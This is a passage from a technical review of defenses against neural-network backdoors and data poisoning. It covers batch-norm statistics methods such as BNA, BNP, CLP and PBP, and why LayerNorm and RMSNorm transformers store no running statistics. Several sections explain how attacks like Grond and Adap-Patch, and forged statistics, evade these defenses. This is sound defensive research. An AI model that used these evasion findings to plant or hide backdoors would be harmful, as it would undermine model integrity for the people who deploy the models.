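Here a shifts the values, b rescales them, and c₀ and c₁ clip the tails. Clipping is included because a trigger can change the shape of a distribution, which matching the mean and variance would not correct. In a network with batch normalization, M and √V replace a and b, and the experiments optimized only M and √V. Gradient descent then reduces the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the histograms' bars. For a ResNet-18, this adjusts fewer than 10,000 numbers, compared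 with about 11 million weights.

BNA therefore uses the stored statistics as a control and does not check them for signs of poisoning. Since it measures the effect of an estimated trigger directly, it doesn't depend on the small effect that poisoned data has on the running averages. Li and colleagues varied the number of poisoned CIFAR-10 images with a faint chessboard trigger from 50 to 250 per source class, or about 0.9% to 4.5% of the training set. The ASR after BNA stayed between 0.9% and 1.7%, with no trend. BNP, by contrast, was less reliable at 1% poisoning than at 10%.

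### Why reversing the shift restores the true class

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified network. Images from the source class and the attacker's target class, the only two classes, each form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation s. Source images with the trigger form a third cloud, with standard deviation s′. The network has one hidden layer with batch normalization, no nonlinear function, and one output per class.

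Consider one hidden neuron. Let p be its mean pre-activation on clean source images, e the amount by which the trigger shifts that mean, and r the ratio s′/s. Triggered images get the clean distribution if the layer replaces M and V with

M* = rM + (1 − r)p + e

V* = r²V

If the trigger shifts the mean without changing the spread, then r = 1 and the correction only adds e to the stored mean. The paper prints the second formula with r, but it should be r², because equal variances require the square and the rest of the proof uses it.

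A number t between 0 and 1 describes a partial correction. The layer uses tM + (1 − t)M* as its mean and t√V + (1 − t)√V* as its standard deviation, so t = 1 is the suspect model and t = 0 is the full correction. According to the theorem, the probability that the network classifies a triggered image correctly falls steadily as t rises. The theorem assumes that the network classifies more than half of each class correctly, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that s′ is no larger than s.

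The proof becomes short if one looks at the score for the source class minus the score for the target class. This difference is Gaussian, so the chance that it is positive depends only on its mean divided by its standard deviation, here called z. For clean source images z has a positive value, z₁, because the network usually gets them right. For triggered images in the suspect model it has a negative value, z₂. Substituting the partly corrected mean and standard deviation gives

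z(t) = (1 − t)z₁ + tz₂

This is a straight line from a positive number down to a negative one, so z and the probability of the true class both fall as t rises. The condition on s′ is unnecessary in this form.

Suppose z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = −2. The suspect model then classifies 93% of clean source images correctly but only 2% of triggered ones. Halfway through the correction, z for the triggered images is −0.25, and the model classifies 40% of them correctly. This rises to 73% at three quarters of the correction and 93% at full correction, the same as for clean images.

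The theorem proves that recovery of the true class falls as the divergence between clean and triggered distributions grows, but only along one particular path between them, with t as a proxy for the divergence. The usual summary omits this restriction, and other ways of reducing the divergence might not help. In the simplified network, the trigger rescales every neuron by the same factor, so correcting each neuron separately also corrects how they vary together. A real trigger may change how neurons vary together, which BNA does not measure.

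### Two models at test time

The altered model is suited to triggered images. On a clean image it would subtract a shift that never happened, so the defender also keeps the suspect model. The suspect model classifies each image first, and its answer stands unless it chooses a class that the detection step flagged as a target. In that case, the altered model classifies the image too. If the two models disagree, the defender uses the altered model's answer and treats the image as triggered.

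The backdoored network therefore stays in use, and a second network checks some of its answers. On CIFAR-10, this check detected 92% to nearly 100% of triggered images, but it also wrongly flagged 6% to 20% of the clean images from the target classes. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points with a single target class. It fell by 1.4 to 4.9 points in an all-to-all attack, where every class is a target.

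Li and colleagues compared BNA with six methods that retrain or prune the suspect model, including NAD and ANP. Of the other four, Neural Cleanse estimates the trigger, as BNA does, and then fine-tunes the network on images that contain the trigger but have correct labels. I-BAU alternates between finding harmful perturbations and training against them. ARGD refines NAD, and MCR combines the suspect model with a second model, in this case a fine-tuned copy. Every method had 1,000 clean images. The table averages the results over six triggers, each used in an all-to-one and an all-to-all attack. Recovery is the share of triggered images classified correctly.

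| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.0 | 90.8 | 4.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 87.6 | 2.6 | 83.2 |
| I-BAU | 87.1 | 10.1 | 74.9 |
| ANP | 84.4 | 15.2 | 66.9 |
| NAD | 88.5 | 10.9 | 75.9 |
| ARGD | 87.4 | 3.2 | 83.2 |
| MCR | 86.5 | 21.4 | 37.5 |
| BNA | 89.2 | 1.3 | 87.4 |

BNA had the best recovery in all twelve cases. Neural Cleanse is the most informative comparison because it also works from an estimated trigger and differs mainly in what it then changes in the model. With 1,000 images, the two methods performed fairly similarly. With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left a BadNets ASR of 25.3% and recovered 68.4% of triggered images, while BNA left an ASR of 1.9% and recovered 88.1%. Fitting a few thousand values evidently takes much less data than retraining millions of weights.

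Triggers that cover the whole image were harder for BNA. Against Blended, it recovered 62.5% of the images but left an ASR of 12.8%, higher than Neural Cleanse, NAD and ARGD did. Against SIG, which overlays a wave pattern, BNA cut ASR to 1.6% but recovered only 33.6% of the images. The model still misclassified most of them, though rarely as the attacker's class. On both triggers, BNA still had the highest recovery of the methods tested.

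Li and colleagues found that BNA also worked against an attack designed to keep the internal values of triggered images close to those of clean ones, which might leave BNA little to correct. BNA reduced the attack's ASR from 99.8% to 0.7%, with a recovery of 85.0%.

*Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, repeats the theorem and the comparison with the six methods. Both versions note that a defender whose network lacks batch normalization can always insert a batch-norm layer between two layers of the trained network. With M = 0, V = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the new layer passes values through essentially unchanged, and the defender can then adjust M and V as in BNA. This idea is untested, because all the networks in the experiments already had batch-norm layers.

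An inserted layer provides the control but has no record of training. Its M and V don't reflect the poisoned data, and passing clean data through the layer would only fill them with clean statistics, so BNP would have no statistics from the poisoned data to compare them with.

### Finding neurons to unlearn in malware classifiers

Estimating a trigger is the fragile step in BNA. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step and uses batch-norm statistics to decide which parts of a network to change during fine-tuning. Its networks classify programs as malware or benign from lists of extracted features. The attacker adds a pattern of features to benign training files, leaving their labels correct, and later adds the same pattern to malware so that the network classifies it as benign.

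PBP begins with a fresh network with random weights, which the paper calls a noise model. The defender trains it on clean data with two goals, to classify files correctly and to imitate the internal statistics of the suspect model:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ (‖μ − μ̃‖ + ‖σ² − σ̃²‖)

The sum runs over the batch-norm layers. The vectors μ and σ² are the means and variances of a layer's channels in the suspect model, μ̃ and σ̃² are those in the new one, and λ sets the weight given to matching these statistics. The idea is that a network can match the statistics of a backdoored model only by rebuilding part of the backdoor. PBP therefore forms the mask from the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest gradients during this training.

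The paper describes the role of the stored statistics in two incompatible ways. According to the text, the new network has to match the mean and variance that the suspect model recorded during training, which included the poisoned files. The statistics would then be a training record, as in BNP. But in the formula and the algorithm, both networks' statistics are computed on the same clean batch. If the experiments followed the formula, M and V were not the target, and poison could influence the mask only through the suspect model's weights.

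The mask also has to work when it is transferred from one network to the other, but two networks trained from different starting points generally don't put the same feature in the same neuron. The imitation term ties each channel's mean and variance to those of its counterpart, which encourages a match but does not guarantee one.

In the second stage, the defender adds random noise to the suspect model's weights and fine-tunes it on the clean data. In alternate rounds there is an extra update that reverses the gradient for the masked neurons:

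w ← w − ηmg

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, η the learning rate, and m is −1 inside the mask and 1 elsewhere. Masked weights move in the direction that increases the loss, while the others are still trained on the task. Because the loss is measured on clean files, this removes the backdoor only to the extent that the mask covers the weights responsible for it. Nguyen and colleagues alternate the updates because constant reversal would damage ordinary classification. A mask of 0.1% left the backdoor working, and one of 15% reduced accuracy too much.

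The paper tests PBP on two datasets. EMBER contains features of Windows programs, and the attack tested on it lets through any malware with the trigger. AndroZoo contains Android apps, and the attack tested on it protects a single malware family. The paper's main claim, that PBP can reduce the attack success rate from 100% to almost zero using 1% of the training data, is based on AndroZoo, where 1% is 983 apps.

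| ρ | ASR before → after PBP (%) | Clean accuracy before → after PBP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.91 → 2.90 | 98.53 → 91.29 |
| 1% | 86.57 → 0.73 | 98.61 → 92.85 |
| 2% | 99.00 → 4.00 | 98.59 → 94.03 |
| 5% | 99.00 → 0.79 | 98.69 → 95.74 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same apps left an ASR of 80% to 100%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the reduction. The loss of clean accuracy is larger than it looks because about 90% of the apps are benign. A program that called every app benign would score 90%, barely less than PBP in the first row. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to benign files that the repaired model calls malware. If these errors account for the whole drop in the first row, the model wrongly flags about 8% of benign apps, and a malware scanner with that many false alarms would be hard to use.

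More clean data restored accuracy but did not reliably lower the attack success rate (ASR). With 5% of the training data, clean accuracy was about 96% and ASR ranged from 8% to 15%. When the clean sample covered only three malware families, the attack still succeeded every time.

On EMBER, PBP reduced ASR from about 99% to between 15% and 18% using 10% of the training data, while all five rival fine-tuning methods left it above 99%. Clean accuracy fell from 99% to about 96.5%. The trigger in this attack consists of features that look benign to any classifier, and it gets 70% of malware past even a model trained without poison. PBP reduced ASR well below that level, so it did more than undo the effect of the poison. It probably made the model more likely to classify any file as malware, which fits the false alarms.

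### Pruning without any data

Channel-Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) needs no clean data. Zheng and colleagues, who also developed BNP, introduced it in *Data-Free Backdoor Removal Based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022). A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. CLP is based on the idea that a small trigger can reverse a decision only if some channels magnify it strongly.

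At inference, a batch-norm layer multiplies a channel's pre-activation by γ/√(V + ε). If a change of size δ reaches the layer, the channel's output therefore changes by at most

‖W‖ · |γ|/√(V + ε) · δ

For a fully connected neuron, ‖W‖ is the length of its weight vector. For a convolutional filter, CLP arranges the weights in a matrix with one row per input channel and takes the largest singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix can stretch a vector. Earlier layers also magnify a change in the picture, but they contribute equally to the bound for every channel in a layer, so they don't affect the ranking. CLP then prunes the channels with unusually large factors, using the same outlier rule as BNP.

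Zheng and colleagues report that CLP performs as well as the leading defenses that use clean data. Unlike BNP, it still works when the supplier has merged the batch-norm layers into the weights, because it needs only the combined slope.

CLP uses V only as a scale factor, which poisoned data can distort in the attacker's favor. For the example neuron from the last section, V is 1.25 at a poisoning rate of 1%, so the factor 1/√V is 0.89. At 10%, V is 3.25 and the factor is 0.55. If the neuron's weights and γ stay the same, this change lowers its bound by 38% and makes it harder for CLP to pick out, even though the higher variance makes it easier for BNP to detect.

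This could help explain why the ASR remaining after CLP rises with the poisoning rate in BackdoorBench. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training also changes W and γ, and more poisoned data may spread the backdoor over more channels.

### Making images from the stored statistics

A defender without data could also try to generate some. In *Dreaming to Distill* (2020), Yin, Molchanov and colleagues presented DeepInversion, which turns random noise into images that a trained classifier recognizes. It keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent. One part of the loss penalizes images that the classifier doesn't assign to their chosen class, and another penalizes images that don't look smooth and natural. A third penalizes differences between the batch's mean and variance at every batch-norm layer and the stored values M and V. The method was originally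 meant for training a second network when the first one's training data were unavailable.

This procedure uses the stored statistics in place of clean data, so it works only if those statistics are clean. Images made this way can't serve as the reference for BNP. They reproduce M and V by design, so the divergence would be close to zero in every channel, even for backdoor neurons.

Fine-tuning on the images is less obviously circular but still risky. At 10% poisoning, a synthetic batch can match the example neuron's stored mean and variance if a tenth of its images activate the neuron as the trigger does, or if the neuron's activations vary more widely across the whole batch. The mean and variance alone can't distinguish these cases. If some images contain something like the trigger, and the suspect model labeled them, fine-tuning on them would reinforce the backdoor.

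The contamination shrinks with the poisoning rate. At 0.1%, the same neuron's M and V are almost what they would be on clean images, so they approximate clean statistics well but provide almost no evidence of poisoning. The images DeepInversion generates could still contain a trigger, however. It optimizes each image so that the suspect model classifies it as a chosen class, and for the attacker's target class, adding a pattern that resembles the trigger may be the easiest way to do this.

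## What the batch-norm signal assumes, and where each assumption fails

DeepInversion works only if the stored statistics are clean, whereas BNP works only if poisoned data has changed them. BNP rests on a short inference: this neuron's stored statistics differ from its statistics on clean images, so it carries a backdoor. The inference needs five assumptions:

- M and V cover a part of training that included poisoned examples.
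- Those examples moved the channel's mean or variance far enough to notice.
- The backdoor depends on a few neurons that respond differently to triggered and clean inputs.
- The values in the model file are the ones that training produced.
- The defender's clean images resemble the clean part of the training data.

BNP prunes neurons unrelated to a backdoor when the last assumption fails, and it can miss backdoor neurons when any of the others fails.

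### Later training can erase the trace

With a momentum of 0.1, a batch's weight in M and V falls to about 0.00003 of its original value after 100 more batches. Zheng and colleagues trained for 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, and 100 batches were less than a third of one pass.

This matters when training has stages and the last one uses no poisoned data. Suppose a company downloads a backdoored network, fine-tunes it on its own clean images and passes it on. After 100 batches the stored statistics describe only clean images, but the backdoor may still work. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on 500 clean images, the clean-label attack still had an ASR of 95.73% and Blended had 90.27%. BNP might find no mismatch in such a network and leave the backdoor in place.

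That conclusion is a deduction from the update rule, not an experimental result, but a repair method in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) relies on the same mechanism. The defender runs images with an estimated trigger through the network, which updates M and V without labels or gradients. Running clean images through the network would overwrite M and V in the same way.

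Clean batches that erase the backdoor's trace from M and V can also make a neuron respond more strongly to the trigger. For the example neuron from the earlier sections, at 10% poisoning, the layer standardizes a triggered value of 5 to (5 − 0.5)/√3.25, or about 2.5. Once clean batches have moved M to 0 and V to 1, the same value becomes 5, so the neuron responds twice as strongly. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a whole network might behave differently, but the update rule doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears along with its trace.

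A defender who can get a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning should examine that one. A smaller momentum would also preserve the trace for longer. With a momentum of 0.01, a batch keeps 37% of its original weight in the running statistics after 100 more batches. But whoever trains the model sets the momentum, and the defender can't change it afterwards.

### A small patch barely moves an average

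Because M and V average over all positions in a channel's map, a small trigger has little effect on them in an early layer. The BadNets trigger that Zheng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 covers 3 × 3 pixels of a 32 × 32 image. After one 3 × 3 convolution, a patch away from the edge affects 5 × 5 positions, which is 25 of 1,024, or 2.4%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the trigger affects only about 0.24% of the values in the average.

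If the trigger moves each of those values by five standard deviations, as in the example neuron, the divergence between stored and clean statistics is about 0.0009, compared with 0.28 if the trigger moved every position. The channel's maximum could still shift in every triggered image, but batch normalization doesn't store the maximum.

Averaging over positions also reduces the noise, which partly makes up for this. With u = 3, BNP's threshold is about four times the sampling noise, so a divergence of 0.0009 needs roughly 4,300 independent clean values to exceed it, or about nine from each of 500 images. A map with 1,024 positions can plausibly provide nine, even though neighboring positions are correlated. At 1% poisoning, the divergence falls by another factor of about 90, so each image would have to provide around 800, which is implausible.

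Later layers are more favorable because each convolution widens the affected block while downsampling shrinks the feature map, so a patch can eventually influence every position. BNP examines all layers and may need to break the backdoor in only one of them. In the original tests at 10% poisoning, it reduced the ASR of this 3 × 3 patch from 100% to 1.60%.

The patch still left a weak signal. In Zheng and colleagues' plots of one late layer, the divergences reach only about 0.002 under BadNets, compared with about 0.8 under Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image. BNP can work with divergences this small because it compares each neuron with the rest of its layer rather than with a fixed threshold. However, this also makes it sensitive to mismatches of the same size from any other source.

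### Backdoors without separate neurons

Some attacks weaken the signal by training the network to keep the internal values of triggered images close to those of clean ones. Zheng and colleagues tested two such attacks. BNP reduced the first attack's ASR from 98.48% to 36.15% and the second's from 100% to 37.4%, while EP reduced them to 3.26% and 24.65%. But an attacker must control training to impose this constraint, and the victim then usually receives only the finished model. Such a victim can't use EP, which needs the poisoned data.

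The constraint lowered clean accuracy. Before any defense, the two networks scored 87.51% and 92.12%, while most of the ordinary backdoored networks in the paper were near 94%. When Zheng and colleagues added a constraint of their own to BadNets, the stronger settings made training fail. At a weaker setting, the attack's success rate was still 100%, and BNP reduced it to 0.32%. These results suggest that an attacker in 2022 could make BNP less effective but could not easily evade it.

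A backdoor can also use neurons that process clean inputs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. The researchers pruned the neurons that fired least on clean data, as in the first stage of fine-pruning, until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. The attack success rate did not change in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network, and fell by at most 28 points in the others. The paper attributes this to the trigger using the same neurons as clean samples.

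Overlap between the neurons used for the backdoor and those used for ordinary inputs is stronger evidence against fine-pruning than against BNP. Fine-pruning targets neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, and shared neurons are not dormant. They may still respond very differently when the trigger is present, and BNP uses that difference to choose which neurons to prune. On CIFAR-10, BNP reduced the success rate of a clean-label attack to 7.03%. Overlap mainly makes pruning more damaging, because removing a shared neuron also removes some of the model's ordinary ability.

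Backdoors that spread over many neurons are harder to remove. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10, found that each failed against at least one defense that prunes or fine-tunes the network, and then presented a new attack called Grond. At 5% poisoning, Grond's ASR was 98.04% with no defense and still averaged 91.71% after four pruning methods, while BadNets averaged 33.90% after the same four. Grond's clean accuracy before pruning was 93.43%, so it did not sacrifice accuracy as the earlier attacks did. At 0.5% poisoning, where BNP would have little signal in any case, Grond's average ASR after pruning was still 86.61%.

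The four methods were fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and reconstructive neuron pruning. BNP was not among them, but another experiment by Xu, Liu and colleagues is relevant to it. They used the real trigger to measure how much each neuron's output changed, and pruned the neurons that changed most. For ten older attacks, some pruning threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. For Grond, pruning these neurons damaged clean accuracy, because the backdoor was not confined to a small group of neurons that could be removed. BNP has only indirect evidence of which neurons are sensitive to the trigger, so its ranking by stored statistics is unlikely to isolate a backdoor that a ranking made with the real trigger could not.

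The newest measurements also show that Grond is hard to see in the weights. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares 15 Grond runs with 28 other models. On a score based on the channel bound that CLP uses, the Grond runs scored between 3.44 and 4.60, and the best of the other models scored 6.04. All 15 runs had an attack success rate of at least 80%.

A different attack, Adap-Patch, left the smallest traces in the network's internal representations of images. Its ASR was at least 80% in 13 of 15 runs and 71.5% in the weakest. The small traces may be the more worrying result for BNP, because it compares internal values and doesn't inspect weights. But neither comparison measures the gap between stored and clean statistics, so we don't know how well BNP would work against Adap-Patch.

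### Whether the stored values are genuine

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls the model file can alter the stored statistics without changing the model's predictions. Testing the model's outputs therefore can't show whether those statistics are genuine, and a match between stored and clean statistics is no reason to trust a model from an unknown supplier.

This limits BNP to cases where the defender trusts the person who trained the model but not the data. BNP is poorly suited to the outsourced training in *BadNets*, where a dishonest service returns the weights. It is better suited to a defender who trained the model on data from strangers, but that defender often still has the data and can use EP or search for the poisoned examples directly. BNP is most useful when an honest party trained the model and can't share the data, such as a hospital that releases a classifier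 but not the patient scans it was trained on.

The same problem arises in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines them. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025), a defense called BNGuard inspects the running statistics of each submitted model and excludes models whose statistics look abnormal. The participants, including any malicious ones, supply these statistics, so the server also has to assume the statistics are genuine.

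### Clean images that don't match the training data

BNGuard works because running statistics respond to unusual training data. In its setting, malicious participants train on out-of-distribution images, which shift the mean and variance of their batches. In BNGuard's experiments, the first batch-norm layer alone gave better protection than the middle layers or all layers together. This fits the arithmetic of small patches, since an unusual image can change every position in the first layer while a patch changes very few.

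But harmless differences in data shift the statistics too. If a defender's photographs come from another camera or season, even a small mismatch can look the same as one caused by poison. At 1% poisoning, the example neuron had a divergence of 0.012. A clean sample produces the same divergence if its mean is off by 0.16 standard deviations or its variance is 20% too low.

Data augmentation can cause a mismatch even when the defender has images from the right source. Many training pipelines randomly crop, flip or recolor each image, and M and V are computed from the altered versions. If the crops pad the edges with black, a neuron that responds to dark borders will have a higher mean in training than on the original images. The defender can apply the same augmentation to the clean sample if the supplier documented it.

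In some channels, the running statistics differ from the batch statistics for reasons unrelated to the defender's sample. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) compares the running statistics of 20 randomly chosen channels in a ResNet-152 with those of two batches. The means were almost equal, but the variances differed in certain channels. The work isn't about backdoors, and 20 channels are a small sample. Still, a mismatch not caused by a backdoor does the most damage when it is in the variance, because variance accounts for over 90% of the example neuron's divergence when poison is rare.

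BNP's relative threshold gives some protection against shifts that raise every divergence in a layer by a similar amount, because no neuron then stands out. But if a shift affects a few channels strongly, BNP prunes those channels. Their large divergences also raise the mean and standard deviation that set the threshold, so a real backdoor neuron may fall below it.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing 10% of the data with distorted images. Their results without distorted images match those for all-to-one BadNets at 10% poisoning, which is one of the easier cases.

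| Distortion | Clean accuracy after BNP (%) | ASR after BNP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.60 | 1.60 |
| Color changes and rotation | 93.56 | 1.52 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 91.17 | 1.58 |
| Warping | 92.62 | 0.96 |
| Snow | 90.99 | 0.95 |

They conclude that BNP still performs well, which is true if performance is measured by ASR. But clean accuracy fell by up to 2.6 points, as one would expect if BNP had pruned neurons that respond to the distortions.

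If a tenth of the defender's sample is snowy, BNP can prune a neuron that responds to snow before it prunes the backdoor neuron. A neuron that responds to snow as the example neuron responds to the trigger has a mean of 0 on ordinary images and 5 on snowy ones. Its activations on the defender's sample have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 3.25, while the stored values are 0 and 1. The divergence is 0.66, more than twice that of the backdoor neuron at 10% poisoning, because extra variance raises the divergence more when it is in the clean sample than when it is in the stored values.

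In that experiment, 90% of the images still matched the training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the whole clean sample. It tested seven purification methods, not including BNP, with samples 5% the size of the original training set. Some samples were images held back from training. Others were images with altered brightness, synthetic images, or ImageNet pictures shrunk to fit CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy after two of the methods treated a BadNets model.

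| Clean sample | ANP (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training data | 89.03 | 88.72 |
| Altered brightness | 86.91 | 88.23 |
| Synthetic | 88.44 | 86.19 |
| From ImageNet | 82.74 | 76.42 |

ASR stayed below 4% in all eight cases, so the wrong data mainly reduced accuracy. ANP is more similar to BNP than fine-tuning is, because it also uses the clean sample to choose which neurons to prune. Its accuracy fell by 6.3 points when the images came from ImageNet, about half the drop for fine-tuning.

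Wei and colleagues also plotted the network's internal features for each sample. Altered brightness shifted them moderately, and the synthetic and ImageNet images shifted them most. These shifts are a more direct reason for concern about BNP, which assumes that the clean sample and the clean training data produce the same internal values. Fine-tuning sometimes benefits from unfamiliar images because they push the weights further from the backdoored starting point. BNP cannot benefit in this way because it never trains on the images.

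The proposed remedy slightly changes each image until the suspect model classifies it more confidently as its correct class. With the ImageNet pictures, this raised accuracy from 82.74% to 86.48% for ANP and from 76.42% to 85.06% for fine-tuning. It might also help BNP by removing harmless mismatches. But because the suspect model guides the changes, they could also move a backdoor neuron's clean statistics closer to its stored ones, hiding the mismatch that BNP uses to detect it.

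Even with well-matched data, BNP's relative threshold can flag neurons in a model without a backdoor, and pruning them can lower accuracy. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this kind of accuracy loss for eight other defenses. They trained a twin of each backdoored model with the same settings but at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor, and applied the same defense to it. On the BadNets models, seven defenses lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined the twin.

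A model without a backdoor lost 3.79 points after fine-pruning when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but only 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Xu, Xu and Zhu did not test BNP this way. Running it on an otherwise identical model trained without poisoned data would show how large the divergences become and how many neurons the threshold removes when there is no backdoor.

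## Why LayerNorm and RMSNorm models keep no running statistics

BNP relies on the statistics stored in a classifier's batch-normalization layers, and can fail when these are out of date, forged or barely changed by the poison. Language models store no such statistics. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of features, often thousands of them. Its normalization layers rescale each vector using only the numbers in that vector, and don't store the means and variances they compute.

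### One token at a time

LayerNorm uses almost the same formulas as batch normalization. The difference is what the average runs over. Batch normalization averages one feature over m examples, while LayerNorm averages the m features h₁ to hₘ of one token:

μ = (h₁ + … + hₘ) / m

σ² = ((h₁ − μ)² + … + (hₘ − μ)²) / m

yᵢ = γᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the shift β, and divides by the root mean square:

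yᵢ = γᵢhᵢ/√((h₁² + … + hₘ²)/m + ε)

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* because they suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. In their tests, it performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes that open-weight language models such as Qwen3 now use it widely.

If we ignore γ, β and ε, a token with the four features 1, 2, 3 and 10 has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of about 3.54 and a root mean square of about 5.34.

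| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After LayerNorm | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| After RMSNorm | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) describes LayerNorm as centering followed by RMSNorm's scaling. Subtracting the mean, 4, from each feature gives −3, −2, −1 and 6. RMSNorm then divides these values by their root mean square, 3.54, which gives the LayerNorm row.

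No other token or text enters these calculations. Batch normalization behaves very differently. Suppose a batch contains this token and one other, whose first feature is 3. Batch normalization turns the 1 into −1, because 1 is the lower of the two values. If the other token's first feature were −1, the same 1 would become +1. LayerNorm gives −0.85 in both cases. (The features themselves may depend on earlier tokens, because a transformer's attention layers pass information between tokens, but normalization adds no further dependence.)

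LayerNorm and RMSNorm normalize each token using only that token's activations, so they need no stored averages at inference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LayerNorm's identical behavior in training and at inference as its key difference from batch normalization.

The saved model contains the learned parameters γ and, for LayerNorm, β. Poisoned examples can influence these, as they can any weight, but γ and β don't record how large a feature was on the training data. Two models could have the same γ even if the values entering the normalization layer were a hundred times larger in one than in the other, because dividing by σ removes the difference in scale before the layer multiplies by γ.

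### Why text models avoid batch normalization

Transformers keep no running statistics partly because they inherited LayerNorm from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one step at a time. *PowerNorm* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers first tried batch normalization for text in these networks. Keeping separate statistics for every step took too much computation and storage. Sharing them across steps avoided this but gave clearly worse results than LayerNorm, which became the default.

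Texts also vary in length, which *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024) gives as the reason batch normalization does not suit language models. Training software usually fills the shorter texts in a batch with padding, which would distort the averages if it were included. But this is more an inconvenience than a barrier, since Shen and colleagues avoided the distortion by treating each non-padding token as a separate example.

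A more serious problem is that batches of text vary widely. Shen and colleagues compared each batch's statistics with the running averages in the first batch-norm layer of two networks, an image classifier and a translation model. The gap was orders of magnitude larger in the translation model, with extreme outliers. Because the network uses batch statistics during training but running averages at inference, a larger gap means that training prepares it less well for inference.

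Token-by-token generation adds two problems for batch normalization. A language model generates each token after seeing the previous ones, so there may be only one new vector to normalize at each step and no batch to average over, and the layer would have to use M and V. During training, a batch average would include tokens from later in the same text, so the normalized values would carry a little information about the words the model is learning to predict. This information is missing when the model generates text.

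### The experiments of 2020 and 2022

Shen and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with batch normalization in small transformers. Wang, Wu and Huang (2022) tested the same change on more tasks in *Understanding the Failure of Batch Normalization for Transformers in NLP*. For translation, both groups changed only the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and kept LayerNorm in the decoder, which writes the translation. Shen and colleagues said they did this because the decoder's gradients were unstable.

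BLEU scores a machine translation by its overlap with a human translation, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Task | LayerNorm, Shen and colleagues | Batch norm, Shen and colleagues | LayerNorm, Wang and colleagues | Batch norm, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English (BLEU) | 35.5 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.0 |
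| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 53.2 | 60.7 | 53.2 | 45.9 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 20.9 | 27.2 | 20.9 | 17.2 |

The two groups agree on translation and contradict each other on language modeling. Their LayerNorm scores are identical, so they differ only on batch normalization, and it is not clear why. Wang and colleagues' result doesn't depend on where the normalization layers are placed. The table gives scores for a transformer that normalizes after each sublayer, but batch normalization also scored better than LayerNorm on WikiText-103 (17.8 to 24.6) when they normalized before each sublayer. The common claim that batch normalization fails on text is therefore too simple. However, these language models had only three or six layers and at most 100 million tokens of training text, so the results are weak evidence about models of today's size.

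Wang and colleagues attribute batch normalization's poor results in transformers to the gap between the statistics it uses in training and at inference. They measured how far a typical batch's statistics lie from those of the whole training set, relative to the standard deviation. In the last batch-norm layer of a large translation model, the gap was 7.9% for the mean and 30.1% for the standard deviation, and batch normalization scored 2.1 BLEU points below LayerNorm. On WikiText-103 the gaps were only 2.4% and 2.5%, and batch normalization did better than LayerNorm. When they added a penalty for the gap to the training loss, batch normalization matched or beat LayerNorm in 17 of 20 settings. The penalty experiment is better evidence than the correlation between gap and performance because it changes the gap directly.

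In another test, which matters more to a defender, they recomputed the stored statistics of the German-to-English models with two more passes over the training data, without changing the weights. The BLEU scores barely moved, from 34.0 to 33.8 in one variant and from 34.8 to 34.9 in the other. The running averages were apparently accurate enough already, and the trouble came from differences between batches. So even when batch normalization works badly in a text model, its stored statistics can still be a usable record of training.

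Power normalization, the remedy Shen and colleagues proposed, also keeps a running statistic. It drops the mean and divides each feature by the square root of a running average of its squared values. This average equals M² + V, so poisoned text would affect it much as it affects M and V separately. In Shen and colleagues' tests, power normalization beat LayerNorm, with a perplexity of 17.9 on WikiText-103. Wang and colleagues got a worse 20.9 or 21.0, and the method failed completely in one translation setting. Power normalization also needed an extra scaling step that is essentially RMSNorm.

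Even these models would not store exactly the statistics BNP needs. Their normalization layers act on the token vector before or after each sublayer, so the stored values describe that vector's features rather than the neurons inside the feed-forward layers. Each of those neurons computes a weighted sum of the features. The mean of that sum follows from the features' means, but its variance also depends on their covariances, which batch normalization does not store.

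### Transformers without normalization layers

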